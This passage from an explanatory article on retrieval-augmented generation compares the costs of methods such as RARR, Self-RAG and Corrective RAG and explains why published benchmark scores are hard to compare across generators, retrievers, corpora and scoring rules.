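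An agent can therefore be worth the extra tokens when the evidence is hard to find. But these figures measure only retrieval and correct answers, so the agent may not have used any of those tokens to compare its final text with its sources.

The work needed to repair a draft depends on its length. If RARR wrote five questions about a draft, it would need one model call to write them, five to compare the evidence with the draft and up to five to edit, plus five web searches. It would skip the edits if the draft passed every comparison. Self-RAG is expensive to set up, since Asai and colleagues trained their models on four A100 processors with labels from GPT-4. Corrective RAG needs only a small evaluator, and developers can attach it to any generator.

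### Why published scores are hard to compare

Many papers copy scores from earlier papers that used different models. *Stop-RAG* (2025) lists the experimental setups used for the published results of several systems that search repeatedly, and describes the results as inconsistent.

| System | Generator | Retriever |
|---|---|---|
| IRCoT and Adaptive-RAG | FLAN-T5 (3 or 11 billion parameters) | BM25 |
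| Iter-RetGen | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | Contriever |
| Self-RAG | Llama 2 7B | E5-large |
| IterDRAG | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gecko |
| Search-o1 | QwQ-32B | Bing web search |

A difference between two rows could come from the method, the generator or the retriever. For instance, *MAIN-RAG* (2025) reports 74.1% on TriviaQA for a method that filters passages with Llama 3 8B. It compares this with Self-RAG's 66.4%, a 2023 figure for a Llama 2 model. But Llama 3 already scored 68.4% without the new method.

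The generator can matter far more than the method. In Yalavarthi's rerun of Corrective RAG, replacing Llama 2 with Phi-3-mini raised the score on ARC-Challenge from 53.7% to 85.2%, while the method added 0.4 points. On PopQA, the choice of generator made little difference to either Corrective RAG (54.9% and 54.4%) or plain RAG (50.5% and 51.4%). Yalavarthi takes the similar Corrective RAG scores as a sign that the correction drives the results, but because plain RAG shows the same pattern, both systems probably depended mostly on whether the search had found the obscure fact.

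*RAGLAB* (2024) uses a better control. Its researchers trained Llama 3 on Self-RAG's data twice, once with the reflection tokens and once without, and used the second model for the other methods. Both models learned from the same questions and answers, so any difference in results comes from the tokens and the procedure.

The document collections also differ. Asai and colleagues used a December 2020 copy of Wikipedia for PopQA because the 2018 copy lacked articles on some of the subjects. A system that searches the 2018 copy cannot find those articles, however well it judges what it retrieves.

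The same name can also refer to different procedures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that Corrective RAG falls back to web search if all documents are "incorrect or ambiguous". In the original method, an Ambiguous verdict keeps the refined passages and adds web results to them. A developer following the guide could build a system that discards useful passages.

Results can change considerably when a paper leaves out details that others need to repeat its experiment. The original MetaRAG paper reported a lead of 13.2 points over plain RAG on HotpotQA, but Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková found a lead of 3.4 points when they repeated the test. Plain RAG scored 6.2 points higher in their test than in the original, and MetaRAG scored 3.6 points lower. The original researchers had not released their baseline prompts, the 500 questions they chose or a full description of how they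 combined keyword and vector search. OpenAI had also updated GPT-3.5 between the two tests.

### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Three automatic rules are common for short answers. Exact match requires the reference answer and nothing else, while containment requires only that the reference appear somewhere in the answer. Word overlap uses

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where P is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. Suppose the reference answer to "Who runs the bank?" is "Okafor".

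| Answer | Exact match | Word overlap | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Okafor has run it since 2015 | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Rao, not Okafor, runs it | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

Containment gives the false answer full marks, and word overlap puts it above the true sentence because it is one word shorter.

*LODESTAR* (2026) compared the original Self-RAG model with a Llama 3.1 8B that had no additional training, giving both the same ten passages per question. The result depended on the scoring rule. Self-RAG scored lower on word overlap, partly because it answered in full sentences, averaging 11.9 words on some of the questions. The two were statistically tied under containment, the rule that Asai and colleagues had used. Self-RAG's choice of passages was sound, since Llama scored about the same with those passages as with ones chosen by a simple measure of uncertainty.

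Human judgement depends less on wording, but it takes time and people disagree. Ferrazzi and colleagues had people compare 312 pairs of answers on English grammar, at about a minute and a half per pair. Two annotators preferred the same answer 71.9% of the time, and the automatic judge's choice matched the human annotators' choice 65.4% of the time.

All three automatic rules measure correctness, and most of these comparisons report only that. *InstructRAG* also scores citations. The biography scores in the comparison by Yan and colleagues measure support from Wikipedia, though not from the cited passage.
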